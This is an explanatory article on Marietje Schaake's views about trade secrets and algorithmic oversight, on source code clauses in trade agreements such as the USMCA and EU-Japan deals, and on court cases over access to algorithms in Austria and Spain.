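# Marietje Schaake on trade secrets, source code clauses and algorithmic transparency

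## What Schaake has said about trade secrets and source code

Marietje Schaake (born 1978) is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy. She argues that companies should not be able to use trade secret protection to keep public authorities from inspecting powerful algorithms. The wider dispute over how much of a company's software a government may demand to see involves both national trade secret law and trade agreements. Some trade agreements now contain a source code clause, which bars governments, with exceptions, from requiring access to or transfer of a foreign company's source code. Schaake has addressed both subjects at different times, and her positions on them appear to conflict.

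Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for Democrats 66, a Dutch liberal party. She was the coordinator for the liberal group, the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe, on the Committee on International Trade (INTA). The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, introduced her in an interview as the group's spokesperson on transatlantic and digital trade and a long-standing advocate of more regulation for digital platforms. After leaving Parliament, she moved to Stanford University as international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and a policy fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She started there on 1 November 2019, according to the author note to her essay *Power of law or law of power?* She has since served on the United Nations advisory body on AI and helped to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose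 AI models.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Recipes, customer lists and the formulas websites use to rank results can all qualify. The law protects such information so that firms will invest in creating it. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) point out that firms can also use this protection against journalists, watchdogs and criminal defendants who want to learn whether a firm's conduct is dangerous, wrongful or biased.

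Source code is the human-readable instructions from which programmers build software. A company can sell a program in a form that only machines read and keep the source code to itself, so source code is often a trade secret. In an algorithm audit, a regulator or independent expert examines an automated system to see whether it meets a legal or technical standard. Auditors may read the source code, run test cases through the system, or study the data behind it. For instance, someone checking a program that flags tax returns for fraud could submit pairs of returns that differ only in the taxpayer's nationality and compare the scores.

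### The case against secrecy

On 4 May 2020, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a commentary of about 500 words by Schaake (2020). Its title, *Trade secrets shouldn't shield tech companies' algorithms from oversight*, is her thesis.

Schaake begins with governments' growing dependence on commercial companies for services and products, which means that digitisation, as she puts it, is often privatisation. A welfare office whose staff once applied written rules by hand may now run a program that a contractor designed. Oversight has not kept up, and Schaake partly blames legislation. In 2016 and 2018, she writes, the United States and the European Union each adopted trade secret laws that fail to clarify exemptions for algorithms that private companies build and governments use.

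Schaake's dates are slightly off. In 2016, Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU adopted its Trade Secrets Directive; 2018 was the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The error doesn't affect her argument, but the correct date means the EU adopted the directive while she was a legislator.

Schaake thought that people debating whether the digital economy needed new regulation were neglecting the enforcement of existing rules. An authority cannot tell whether a company respects fair competition, non-discrimination or free speech if it cannot find out what the company's system does. She therefore wants "the proper authorities" to be able to look "under the algorithmic hood". How closely they look should depend on the scale of the data the company processes and on its impact on the public interest.

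Using scale and impact to decide whom to inspect is sensible but difficult. Scale is easy enough to estimate from outside, but impact is often what an inspector is trying to establish. A small program that decides who receives disability benefit may matter more to the people it affects than a large one that recommends films. Legislators would need a proxy for impact, such as the number of users or the kind of decision at stake, to choose whom to inspect, but Schaake does not propose one.

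Schaake uses Coca-Cola to show that she is not asking for anything radical. Regulators can assess the drink's effects on health, she observes, without anyone printing the recipe on the front page of the *New York Times*. The comparison distinguishes disclosure to the public from disclosure to an authority, which companies tend to conflate when they plead secrecy. A trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, but they do not learn it from a regulator who keeps it confidential. Confidential inspection gives access to an authority or auditor who must not publish what they see.

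But the comparison with cola doesn't fully support Schaake's case for looking inside software. A food laboratory can buy a bottle in a shop and learn a good deal about its sugar and caffeine without the manufacturer's help. If software were like that, authorities could test it from outside and leave the company's secrets alone. Her case therefore depends on outside testing missing something important. That may well happen, since a program, unlike a bottle of cola, can treat two users differently and can change overnight, but Schaake asserts the need to look inside without arguing for it.

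Schaake wants a middle way between publishing a company's business model and leaving it unexamined. Ideally, she says, the United States and the EU would set a standard together for the democratic world. At the least, each should clarify and update the exemptions in its own trade secret law. She names no case in which a trade secret claim defeated an investigation, and no method of audit. She does not say which authorities are the proper ones or what duties of confidence would bind them. She also does not mention any trade agreement or use the words "source code".

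The scope of the proposal is also imprecise. Schaake's complaint about the two laws covers only algorithms that governments use, but her opening sentence and her remedy cover the most powerful algorithms in general, including those that shape what people read and buy. The difference matters because a government can refuse to buy a system unless the contract gives it a right of inspection. It has no such bargaining power over a social network that its citizens use, so it needs a statute there.

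Keller and Aplin share Schaake's worry but criticise the kind of remedy she prefers. In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, they accept that the public understands AI systems poorly and that many people see trade secret claims as a potential barrier to disclosure. But they argue against carving areas of public interest out of trade secret law, because they expect such exemptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. Their subject is the public's right to know, so their objection applies most strongly to exemptions that open information to everybody. Schaake's inspectors would keep what they learn confidential, which makes over-inclusion a smaller risk in her proposal. However, an exemption for cases "when democratic oversight is at stake", as she puts it, would still leave companies and courts unsure when it applies.

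Schaake made the same complaint more fully in *Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny*, published in the *Financial Times*. Governments, she writes, now entrust private software with tasks such as managing traffic, matching pupils to schools and predicting drought. She says many companies actively prevent accountability by citing rules that protect trade secrets. She accepts that companies have a fair claim to protect proprietary information from competitors, but wants lawmakers to clarify how far that claim extends when democracy and the rule of law are involved.

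The column makes two points that the Brookings article does not. The first is that companies had also invoked the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to refuse scientists access to data for research. A reform confined to trade secrets would therefore leave them another ground for refusal. The second concerns AI companies' promises that their products are fair, explainable or ethical. Schaake replies that nobody can test such promises without benchmarks and access to the underlying data. She asks for data and information in general, for researchers and citizens as well as regulators, and an authority might meet much of that demand without reading any source code.

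### The 2017 report on digital trade

Three years earlier, Schaake had asked for a limit on what governments may demand from software companies. In 2017 she was INTA's rapporteur for "Towards a digital trade strategy", which meant she drafted the committee's report and steered it to a vote. It was an own-initiative report, which states the Parliament's position but does not bind the European Commission, which negotiates trade agreements for the EU.

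Schaake discussed source code in a preparatory working document. Malcolm (2017), then an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, quoted long passages of it to a mailing list on trade and the internet in *EU Committee on International Trade working document "Towards a digital trade strategy"*. Schaake wrote that some countries let a company into their market only if it discloses its source code and hands it over to the state. She judged this disproportionate as a blanket requirement, but allowed that a government might have legitimate reasons in exceptional cases, such as public procurement for critical infrastructure.

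Schaake took much the same approach to encryption in the document. She suggested that trade agreements could stop governments from forcing companies to reveal the cryptographic technology in their products as a condition of manufacture or sale. She thought that rules on encryption, net neutrality and forced data localisation (the demand that companies keep data within a country's borders) could help protect freedom of speech abroad as well as serve commercial interests. But she wanted to keep personal data out of trade negotiations altogether.

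Her draft resolution turned the complaint about source code into a request for a treaty rule. It deplored the practice, called it disproportionate as a blanket requirement and asked the Commission to prohibit governments that sign free trade agreements from engaging in it. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records, preserves the wording in *2 Amendments of Fernando RUAS related to 2017/2065(INI)*. Ruas, a fellow member, wanted only to change "deplores" to "strongly deplores". The draft paragraph omits the exception for critical infrastructure that Schaake had spelled out in the working document.

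Members of four committees tabled 333 amendments to the draft and the accompanying opinions, according to Parltrack. One proposed a proviso that the ban should not prevent state authorities from promoting software transparency, encouraging the publication of source code as free and open source software, or sharing data under open licences. Schaake did not table this amendment. Parltrack's *Activities of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2017/2065(INI)* lists fourteen amendments under her name, none of them to the source code paragraph. INTA accepted the proviso, which appears in the Swedish version of the final committee text, the European Parliament's *Betänkande om en digital handelsstrategi* (2017).

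The proviso covers less than regulatory oversight requires. A government that promotes transparency or encourages open source software is asking companies to cooperate. A regulator investigating an unwilling company has to compel it, and the proviso does not mention compulsion. The next paragraph of the European Parliament text mentions supervision, but to defend requirements that a company keep a local presence so that authorities can enforce the law.

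The European Parliament's *Towards a digital trade strategy (short presentation)* (2017) records word for word Schaake's speech in the plenary debate of 11 December 2017. She warned that private companies were in effect setting the norms of the digital economy, and said they could not be left to safeguard fair competition, net neutrality and data protection. She did not mention source code, but other speakers did. Viviane Reding, a former commissioner who followed the report for the centre-right group, listed the compulsory transfer of source code among the things Europe should refuse. Věra Jourová replied for the Commission that the EU's agreement with Japan already contained "ambitious rules prohibiting mandatory source code disclosure".

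On this point, Schaake's report asked for something the Commission was already doing. Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 510 votes to 95, with 17 abstentions, and its official summary, *Towards a digital trade strategy*, includes the request for a ban. Ermert (2017), in *European Parliament Wants To Write The Rules For Digital Trade*, reported after the vote that Schaake criticised the Japan agreement because it still lacked a chapter on data flows.

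DIGITALEUROPE, the association of Europe's digital technology companies, had praised the main principles of the working document. When INTA adopted the report, the association thanked Schaake by name and welcomed the attention to source code. Not every line of the resolution can fairly be attributed to Schaake as rapporteur, because resolutions are compromises among political groups, but the ban was in her draft before anyone amended it.

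### Market entry and inspection

In 2017 Schaake wanted to stop governments from demanding source code, and in 2020 she wanted governments to look inside algorithms. These positions are easier to reconcile than they may sound, because she was objecting to one kind of demand and calling for another.

Schaake's report condemned forcing companies to hand over source code as a condition of market access, along with other forms of what it called digital protectionism. This would happen, for example, if a foreign trade ministry required a company that sells software for screening job applicants to deposit its complete source code before entering the market, gave no reason, and kept a copy that might reach a local rival. In 2020, Schaake asked for something close to a targeted inspection. If a labour inspectorate received complaints that the same software rejected older applicants, it would send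 two engineers to examine the system on the company's premises, and they would take away only their findings. A government can consistently forbid itself the first kind of demand and keep the power to make the second.

The 2017 resolution and the Brookings article conflict over a law that would ban the sale of software for screening job applicants until an inspector had examined it, including its source code. The law would aim to prevent discrimination, and the inspector would keep the code confidential. But it would make market entry conditional on disclosure to a state authority, and it would be a blanket requirement because it would apply to every seller. As worded, the 2017 resolution calls for the EU to agree by treaty not to pass such a law. The reasoning in the Brookings article suggests that a democracy may well need one, at least where the system affects many people.

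The working document left more room for exceptions than the resolution did. In it, Schaake introduced critical infrastructure with "such as", which leaves the list of exceptional cases open, so a regulator with a good reason could ask to be added. The resolution kept the word "blanket" but listed no exceptions. Schaake's complaint was about the conduct of other countries, but the request was for a prohibition on "signatory governments". Because the EU signs its own trade agreements, the rule would also bind Europe, protecting foreign companies there as well as European companies abroad.

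Her two aims are therefore compatible, but her 2017 report does little to secure her 2020 aim. Whether such a ban obstructs inspection depends on the exceptions that negotiators write into each treaty, and she gave them no instructions about regulators in her report. The most likely explanation is that she was thinking of authoritarian governments' demands on European exporters, and that trade debates did not yet cover auditing algorithms.

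In April 2018, four months after the vote and while still a member of Parliament, Schaake wrote in the *Guardian* about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. In the article, *Algorithms have become so powerful we need a robust, Europe-wide response*, she argued that Europe needed mechanisms for oversight and accountability, and that it had to verify rather than simply trust the companies. She was therefore interested in inspection before she went to Stanford, and for more than a year she held that interest while also working on trade.

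### Later books and interviews

Schaake has since widened her argument from technology companies' secrecy to their power. Her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) is about technology companies that take over functions of the state. In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, she explained that the title refers to democratic governments losing power to those companies. In another interview about the book, Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup*, she gives the example of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware gives anyone who can pay the capabilities of an intelligence service.

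Schaake's example of Kenya's 2017 election is closer to the outsourcing she described in 2020. Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check* discusses her account of the election, in which voting technology from the French company Safran failed and Kenya had to annul the vote. Schaake, who was chief observer of the EU's election mission there, blames democratic states for making too little effort to hold their companies to democratic standards. The Brookings article lacks a case of this kind. However, the Kenyan case illustrates dependence on a supplier, and neither Schaake nor her interviewer attributes the failure to a trade secret.

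Schaake has strengthened her claim about digitisation and privatisation. In 2020 she said that digitisation "often" meant privatisation. In May 2025 she advised the Dutch Senate in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (Schaake, 2025) that it almost always did, and that each new technology a country embraced, including AI, gave companies more power. Her Dutch book *De Machtscode* (2026) is about the struggle of interests behind AI and the threat it poses to democracy.

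There is no known statement by Schaake against source code clauses, either from her years in Parliament or from the interviews and papers that followed *The Tech Coup*, but others have criticised them. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the clauses could severely limit the EU's ability to audit AI systems, despite their exceptions for public authorities. *EU Digital Trade Rules*, a 2023 study with a preface by Helmut Scholz, a member of the European Parliament, counts the ban on source code disclosure among the most dangerous of the EU's digital trade rules. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents show that a digital trade agreement led the Commission to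 restrict the access of authorities and outside auditors to source code in its planned AI rules.

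## What source code clauses in trade agreements forbid and allow

The ban Schaake called for in her 2017 report was already entering trade law. In 2015, twelve Pacific countries, including the United States and Japan, put a source code clause in the draft Trans-Pacific Partnership. IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) printed the wording during a public argument over whether it would interfere with free software licences. The United States then withdrew, and the other eleven countries kept the clause in a successor agreement, the CPTPP. *Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) dates the first binding clauses to 2018.

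Governments adopted the clauses because they feared forced technology transfer, in which a country admits a foreign company only if it gives up valuable know-how. Irion traces this fear to disputes between technology exporters, such as the EU and the United States, and countries such as China. She quotes an OECD paper about officials who use registration and approval procedures to obtain proprietary information they do not appear to need.

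However, most of the countries that exchange these promises are not the ones exporters worry about. Irion points out that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, Britain or the United States of forcing technology transfers. They include the clause in agreements with one another as a template for later negotiations. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 agreement that includes China and ten Southeast Asian countries, has no such clause.

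In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) find little compelling evidence that source code clauses give companies extra protection, because the governments that force disclosure have not signed them. That is fair so far, but the clauses may become useful if such governments accept them later. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 and would have to accept its source code clause to become a member.

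### The EU-Japan clause

Under Article 8.73 of the EU-Japan agreement, neither side may demand a copy of, or access to, source code owned by a person or company of the other. The clause prevents a French ministry from demanding a Japanese carmaker's code, but it does not protect French carmakers from France or American carmakers from either side. A footnote extends the ban to software inside products. The ban applies even when the demand is not a condition of market entry, so it also covers products already on sale.

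Companies may still share their code under a commercial contract or volunteer it, for example to win government business. *EU-Japan trade agreement enables Internet of Cheating Things*, by FFII, a European group that campaigns on software law, reviews the remaining exceptions. Article 8.73 of the agreement leaves room for competition law, intellectual property rights and measures under Article III of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. FFII reads Article III as a rule against discrimination, but in the current version of the procurement agreement it contains exceptions for security and for aims such as public safety. The EU-Japan agreement also has a security exception that covers the whole treaty, and the chapter containing Article 8.73 has exceptions for financial regulation and general public interests.

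None of the exceptions in the article names an authority that enforces discrimination, environmental or product safety law. Such an authority has to rely on the general exceptions, which resemble Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a WTO treaty. Its demand must serve a listed aim, such as public order, the protection of life or health, or compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the treaty. The demand must also be necessary, which is hard to show if a less restrictive measure would have worked as well. It must not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a restriction on trade. Irion notes that the government that made the demand bears the burden of proof.

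Vrijschrift, a Dutch digital rights group, objected to the clause in June 2018, before the EU had signed. It wrote to the Dutch parliament that the clause would undermine the investigation of algorithms just as European politicians were calling for more transparency. EDRi's *EU – Japan trade agreement undermines algorithmic transparency* (2018) reproduces the letter. National parliaments had no vote on ratification, so Vrijschrift asked the Dutch parliament to make a scrutiny reservation, a formal demand for time to examine the agreement. The group cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. According to Irion, American academics later found the offending section by reading the code.

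The scandal tests Vrijschrift's objection. If a European environmental regulator suspected a Japanese carmaker of the same trick and demanded the engine code, it would breach Article 8.73 unless the general exceptions justified the demand. They probably would, since exhaust fumes harm health and a program written to cheat emissions tests would pass them. But the regulator would have to defend its demand as a justified breach, whereas the clause could have given it an express power to inspect the code. Vrijschrift was right that the listed exceptions are narrow, but such audits are still possible under the clause, though legally risky.

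### The North American clause

Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose full chapter appears in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), has a narrower ban and a broader exception for regulators. None of the three governments may demand source code from another member's companies "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software or of products that contain it. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The chapter defines an algorithm broadly, as any set sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result.

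The second paragraph lets a regulatory body or court require a company to preserve its source code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The authority must have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and a footnote preserves the code's trade secret status. This is close to the confidential inspection Schaake wanted.

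The digital trade chapter does not cover government procurement, or information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), Canada's official interpretation of the treaty, confirms that Article 19.16 does not apply when a government buys software. A welfare office can therefore insist on seeing a system's code before it signs the contract. This answers much of Schaake's complaint about algorithms that governments use. But Jones and colleagues point to two gaps in such exclusions. A private provider that runs an outsourced public service may buy its own software, and a government's supplier may depend on an AI system from another company further up the supply chain.

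The USMCA's general exceptions, which also draw on GATS, and its security exception are available for Article 19.16. Irion considers security exceptions easier to invoke than general ones.

### Three rules for hiring software

Suppose a company in Texas sells software in Canada that ranks job applicants, and Canada wants to know whether it discriminates against older people.

Article 19.16 forbids the first possible rule, a duty to file source code with the labour ministry before sale, because filing would be a condition for sale. The exception for regulators does not cover this rule, since vendors would have to file even if no one was investigating them. Canada could still invoke the general exceptions by arguing that it needs the code to enforce its discrimination law. The United States would reply that Canada could test the software from outside, or wait for a complaint and then ask for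 the code. Canada's argument that filing is necessary becomes weaker the better those alternatives work.

A narrower version of this rule would be harder to judge. Canada might send an inspector to examine each product's code before approving the product, without keeping a copy. Irion reads the exception as limited to individual cases after a product is on the market. But the text does not include the words "after sale", and Canada could argue that examining one named product counts as "specific". A panel might reject that argument if the inspections became routine, because the exception would then negate the ban.

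Article 19.16 also allows Canada to order the company to produce its source code in an investigation of alleged age discrimination, provided that the investigators have safeguards against leaks. The code must go "to the regulatory body", so Canada could probably use a contractor who works under the regulator's control. The wording does not cover a law that requires vendors to give their code to independent private auditors.

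The third rule would require the vendor to allow black-box testing, in which inspectors submit invented applications and read the scores. Irion (2021), in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law*, argues that compulsory black-box audits violate the clause too, although most people would say they involve no access to source code. Her reason is that software interfaces, through which inputs go in and outputs come out, are themselves written in source code. Jones and colleagues also think that even a fairly narrow definition of source code may include interfaces.

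This argument is weak where testers only use an interface. Anyone who fills in a form on a website sends data through its code without gaining access to it. The argument is stronger if the law makes vendors hand over an interface's internal design. The USMCA's reference to algorithms also strengthens it somewhat, because a company could say that a tester who runs an algorithm at will has "access" to it. The duty to allow black-box testing is therefore open to challenge, but probably lawful.

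For a Japanese vendor selling in the EU, the main difference concerns the investigation:

| Rule | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU-Japan, Article 8.73 |
|---|---|---|
| File source code before sale | Breach, unless the general exceptions apply | Breach, unless the general exceptions apply |
| Produce source code in a discrimination investigation | No breach, given safeguards | Breach, unless the general exceptions apply |
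| Allow black-box testing | Arguable, probably no breach | Arguable, with a weaker case for a breach because the article does not mention algorithms |

### Source code and model weights

If the hiring software is an AI model, an inspector may learn little from its source code. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, contain what it has learned about applicants. Neither treaty defines "source code," so it is unclear whether the term covers weights, and therefore whether a government may demand them as a condition for sale.

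Treaty law gives an undefined term its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Irion starts from the dictionary definition of source code, "a program in a source language", and finds that it covers machine learning algorithms when they are expressed in source code, including machine-generated code. Weights are not source code, because nobody writes them and a programmer cannot read them as instructions. The USMCA's addition of algorithms changes little, because it covers only those expressed in source code, and developers store weights separately.

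Jones and colleagues are less confident. Computer scientists told them that the field has no settled definition of source code, and that people often use "code" for machine learning models as well. In their view, a panel might reasonably extend the clause to algorithms, training data and related components. Negotiators can limit this risk with a footnote like the one in Britain's agreement with Ukraine, which includes algorithms embedded in source code but excludes any other expression of them, such as a prose description. Weights on their own are better read as falling outside the present wording of Articles 8.73 and 19.16, but a government that relied on this reading would be taking a risk.

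### The policies at risk

Irion wrote her 2021 study for the German federation of consumer organisations, while the EU was proposing a source code clause at the WTO. She warned that the clause would endanger three policies unless they fitted the general exceptions. The European Commission wanted certified centres to test high-risk AI before sale. Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended that authorities monitor potentially harmful systems continuously through a live interface. The draft Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data through interfaces. Irion advised the Commission to drop the clause or confine it to forced technology transfer.

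Article 8.73 already bound the EU towards Japan when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which provides access for researchers, and the AI Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before sale. The clause evidently did not make such laws impossible. Irion herself wrote in 2022 that a duty to assess only high-risk systems would fit the general exceptions more easily than a broader duty.

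Jones, Irion and their colleagues are most concerned about checks before sale. They argue that without early access to source code, an authority may learn of a breach only after it has harmed someone. They regard the CPTPP as especially restrictive. It lets governments require a company to change its code to comply with the law, but has no exception that lets regulators see the code. However, it covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure, which Schaake had used as an example in her working document.

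The agreement between Britain and Ukraine improves on this by allowing access for conformity assessment bodies, which check products against legal standards, but it does not define those bodies. Jones and colleagues object that it leaves out trade unions and consumer groups that may want to examine a system before anyone uses it. Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and protect companies through trade secret rules. If the clauses stay, they want negotiators to define source code narrowly, exclude interfaces and add a broad exception for regulation.

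### The case for the clauses

Defenders of the clauses emphasise certainty for business. *Reinforce, Don't Reopen*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, values digital trade across North America's borders at more than $250 billion a year and counts source code protection among the rules that support it. It recommends dealing with AI in a side letter rather than reopening the USMCA's digital trade chapter, which it says would unsettle investors. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, lists source code protection among the chapter's most important commitments because it safeguards intellectual property from forced disclosure.

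CSIS and ITIF do not examine whether the exceptions leave regulators enough room, but there is a good case that the USMCA's exceptions do. Any regulatory body can obtain source code for a specific investigation, and the clause does not stop a government from requiring vendors to test their products and report the results. It mainly rules out routinely collecting code from everyone. Irion accepts that not every audit needs source code, and says that reading code works well in a highly targeted investigation of a known problem. Article 19.16 permits that kind of investigation.

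This argument is weaker for the EU-Japan clause, which has no comparable exception, and it does not address harm that only an early look at the code could prevent. Even under the USMCA, it assumes that complaints or outside tests will give regulators a reason to investigate, but rejected applicants may never suspect that software treated them unfairly.

ITIF also wants to narrow the USMCA's exclusion for procurement. Governments that require data to be kept within the country would have to show that this is necessary to protect sensitive information, and the other two governments could object. The proposal is aimed at data localisation, but if negotiators narrowed the exclusion for the whole chapter, public bodies could lose their freedom to demand source code from suppliers.

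### Disputes and deterrence

A treaty's wording shows when one government may bring a case against another. The Texas company could not normally invoke Article 19.16 itself because, as Jones and colleagues explain, source code clauses give software owners no right to do so. It would have to persuade the US government to act. If a panel then found a breach, Canada would face pressure to change its rule or accept trade retaliation.

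Irion's 2022 paper relies on treaty texts and scholarship and cites no panel ruling on a source code clause. Even if no government had ever brought a case, the clauses could still do harm, because ministries may drop a proposal when their trade lawyers object, long before another government could complain. An absence of cases could also simply mean that regulators have rarely wanted source code.

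Showing deterrence requires evidence of what officials did. Jones and colleagues offer only one example, the EU's narrowing of its planned AI rules, which they take from the press report on the internal Commission documents that Irion obtained. Internal documents are the right kind of evidence, but the brief does not independently confirm the example.

The United States also withdrew its support for source code clauses in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate AI. New Zealand stopped negotiating them after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in algorithms. Both governments took the risk seriously, but neither cited an inspection that a clause had prevented.

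### Where the clauses stand in 2026

In talks at the WTO on an electronic commerce agreement, the EU, Japan, the United States and others wanted a source code clause, which China and many developing countries opposed. The negotiators left the clause out of the text they published in July 2024. Sixty-seven WTO members signed the agreement in March 2026, and ITIF calls it much weaker than the USMCA's digital chapter. The EU still includes the clause in its own agreements, including the digital trade agreement it signed with Singapore in 2025 and the one it has negotiated with South Korea.

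The three USMCA countries began a compulsory review of their agreement on 1 July 2026. The United States announced that it would not extend the agreement in its current form. The agreement, including Article 19.16, remains in force, and the parties will now review it every year.

On 22 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, asking him to remove the source code provisions from any revised agreement (Office of Representative Schakowsky, 2026). They accuse technology lobbyists of trying to extend the provisions so that governments could not request information on how model weights operate. If lobbyists are asking for that, companies presumably doubt that the present text covers weights. They also claim that source code secrecy makes it "virtually impossible" for regulators to hold AI companies to account. That overstates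 the effect of Article 19.16, which has an exception for investigations that they mention themselves. Their claim that secrecy makes proactive regulation harder is more plausible.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* raises the same concern from a Canadian perspective and warns that the clause could impede efforts to address how social media algorithms affect children's mental health. In its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible outcomes of the review, but it found no comprehensive American or Mexican digital trade proposal in published government texts.

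## How trade secret claims have fared in law and in court

Companies cannot normally enforce the source code clauses in trade agreements, so a company that wants to withhold its software usually relies on trade secret law instead. Schaake wrote in 2020 that the American and European trade secret laws "fail to clarify exemptions" for algorithms that governments use. Both laws do exempt public authorities in general terms, but neither gives them the power to inspect anything. That power has to come from other legislation.

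### What the laws exempt

Trade secret law mainly prohibits misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or revealing a secret by wrongful means. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, wrongful means include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. EU Directive 2016/943 covers unauthorised access and copying, and other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. An engineer who copies the source code of hiring software and sells it to a competitor misappropriates a secret under both laws. However, a competitor can generally buy the software and lawfully work out its methods by testing it, unless a contract forbids the testing.

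The American exemption for government covers "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity", whether federal, state or local, according to the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*. The law neither prohibits such activity nor gives anyone grounds to sue over it. The exemption predates the act Schaake criticised, since *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2014) dates it to 1996. When Congress gave companies a federal right to sue in 2016, it extended the exemption to those lawsuits.

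Article 1 of the directive leaves in force any EU or national rule that requires a company, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities that need them for their duties. It also preserves rules that let authorities publish information they have received from businesses.

Neither law, then, plainly extends a company's right to sue a thief into a right to refuse a regulator. Suppose a labour inspectorate orders the maker of the hiring software to produce its code. If another statute gives the inspectorate that power, the company has no claim under the American act, and the directive does not excuse it from complying. If no statute does, the company can refuse to hand over the code whether or not it is secret, and a clearer exemption in trade secret law would not help the inspectorate.

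The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one law that grants this power. Article 58 entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their tasks, and Article 54 binds their staff to professional secrecy during and after their term of office. Together, these articles allow the kind of confidential inspection Schaake wanted, but only for systems that process personal data. She was right that neither trade secret law has a rule specific to algorithms. But the general exemptions cover algorithms as they do other trade secrets, so the larger gap is in the laws that give inspectors their powers.

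Both laws also protect whistleblowers. Under the U.S. Code, individuals are immune if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an employee who sends the secret to a newspaper. The directive is more generous, protecting people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the general public interest and making an exception for freedom of expression, including that of the media.

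### A credit score in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

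CK won in October 2019. The decision became final, but the company gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The court's expert thought the company should give her the formula and the values it had assigned to her. The expert also thought it should supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

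The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, because she would not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that a member state may not settle that question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

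Companies can therefore still claim secrecy, but they no longer decide whether the claim succeeds. The ruling also allows for the possibility that an explanation is false. CK had good reason to doubt what the company had told her, and a plain explanation would be no easier for her to verify. An authority or court with the formula, the data and the necessary expertise can check the explanation.

The case supports Schaake's complaint that the law is unclear, but for affected people rather than authorities. Dun & Bradstreet was resisting disclosure to CK, and the case did not involve any refusal to show the formula to the authority. A recital in the directive says that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their personal data, yet CK was still in court more than five years after she had won. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated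 credit assessment* (2025), explains that the national court still had to decide the dispute.

### A benefits program in Madrid

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Suppliers enter an applicant's details, and the program shows a green or a red flag. It normally gives no reasons when it rejects an applicant. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for the source code. Civio said it had found errors, including widows who were wrongly refused the discount.

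Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about access to public information, ruled in February 2019 that Civio should receive the technical specification and the test results but not the code. Two courts upheld that decision. In February 2025, while its appeal was before the Supreme Court, Civio accused the government in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) of using intellectual property as an excuse. Civio won in September with the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), almost seven years after its complaint to the council.

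The state relied on its own copyright in the program and on public security, and no company claimed a trade secret. The court accepted that copyright protected the code but gave that protection little weight. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the state had created BOSCO because the law required it, not to compete in a market. The court added that the state could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or sign an undertaking to limit its use.

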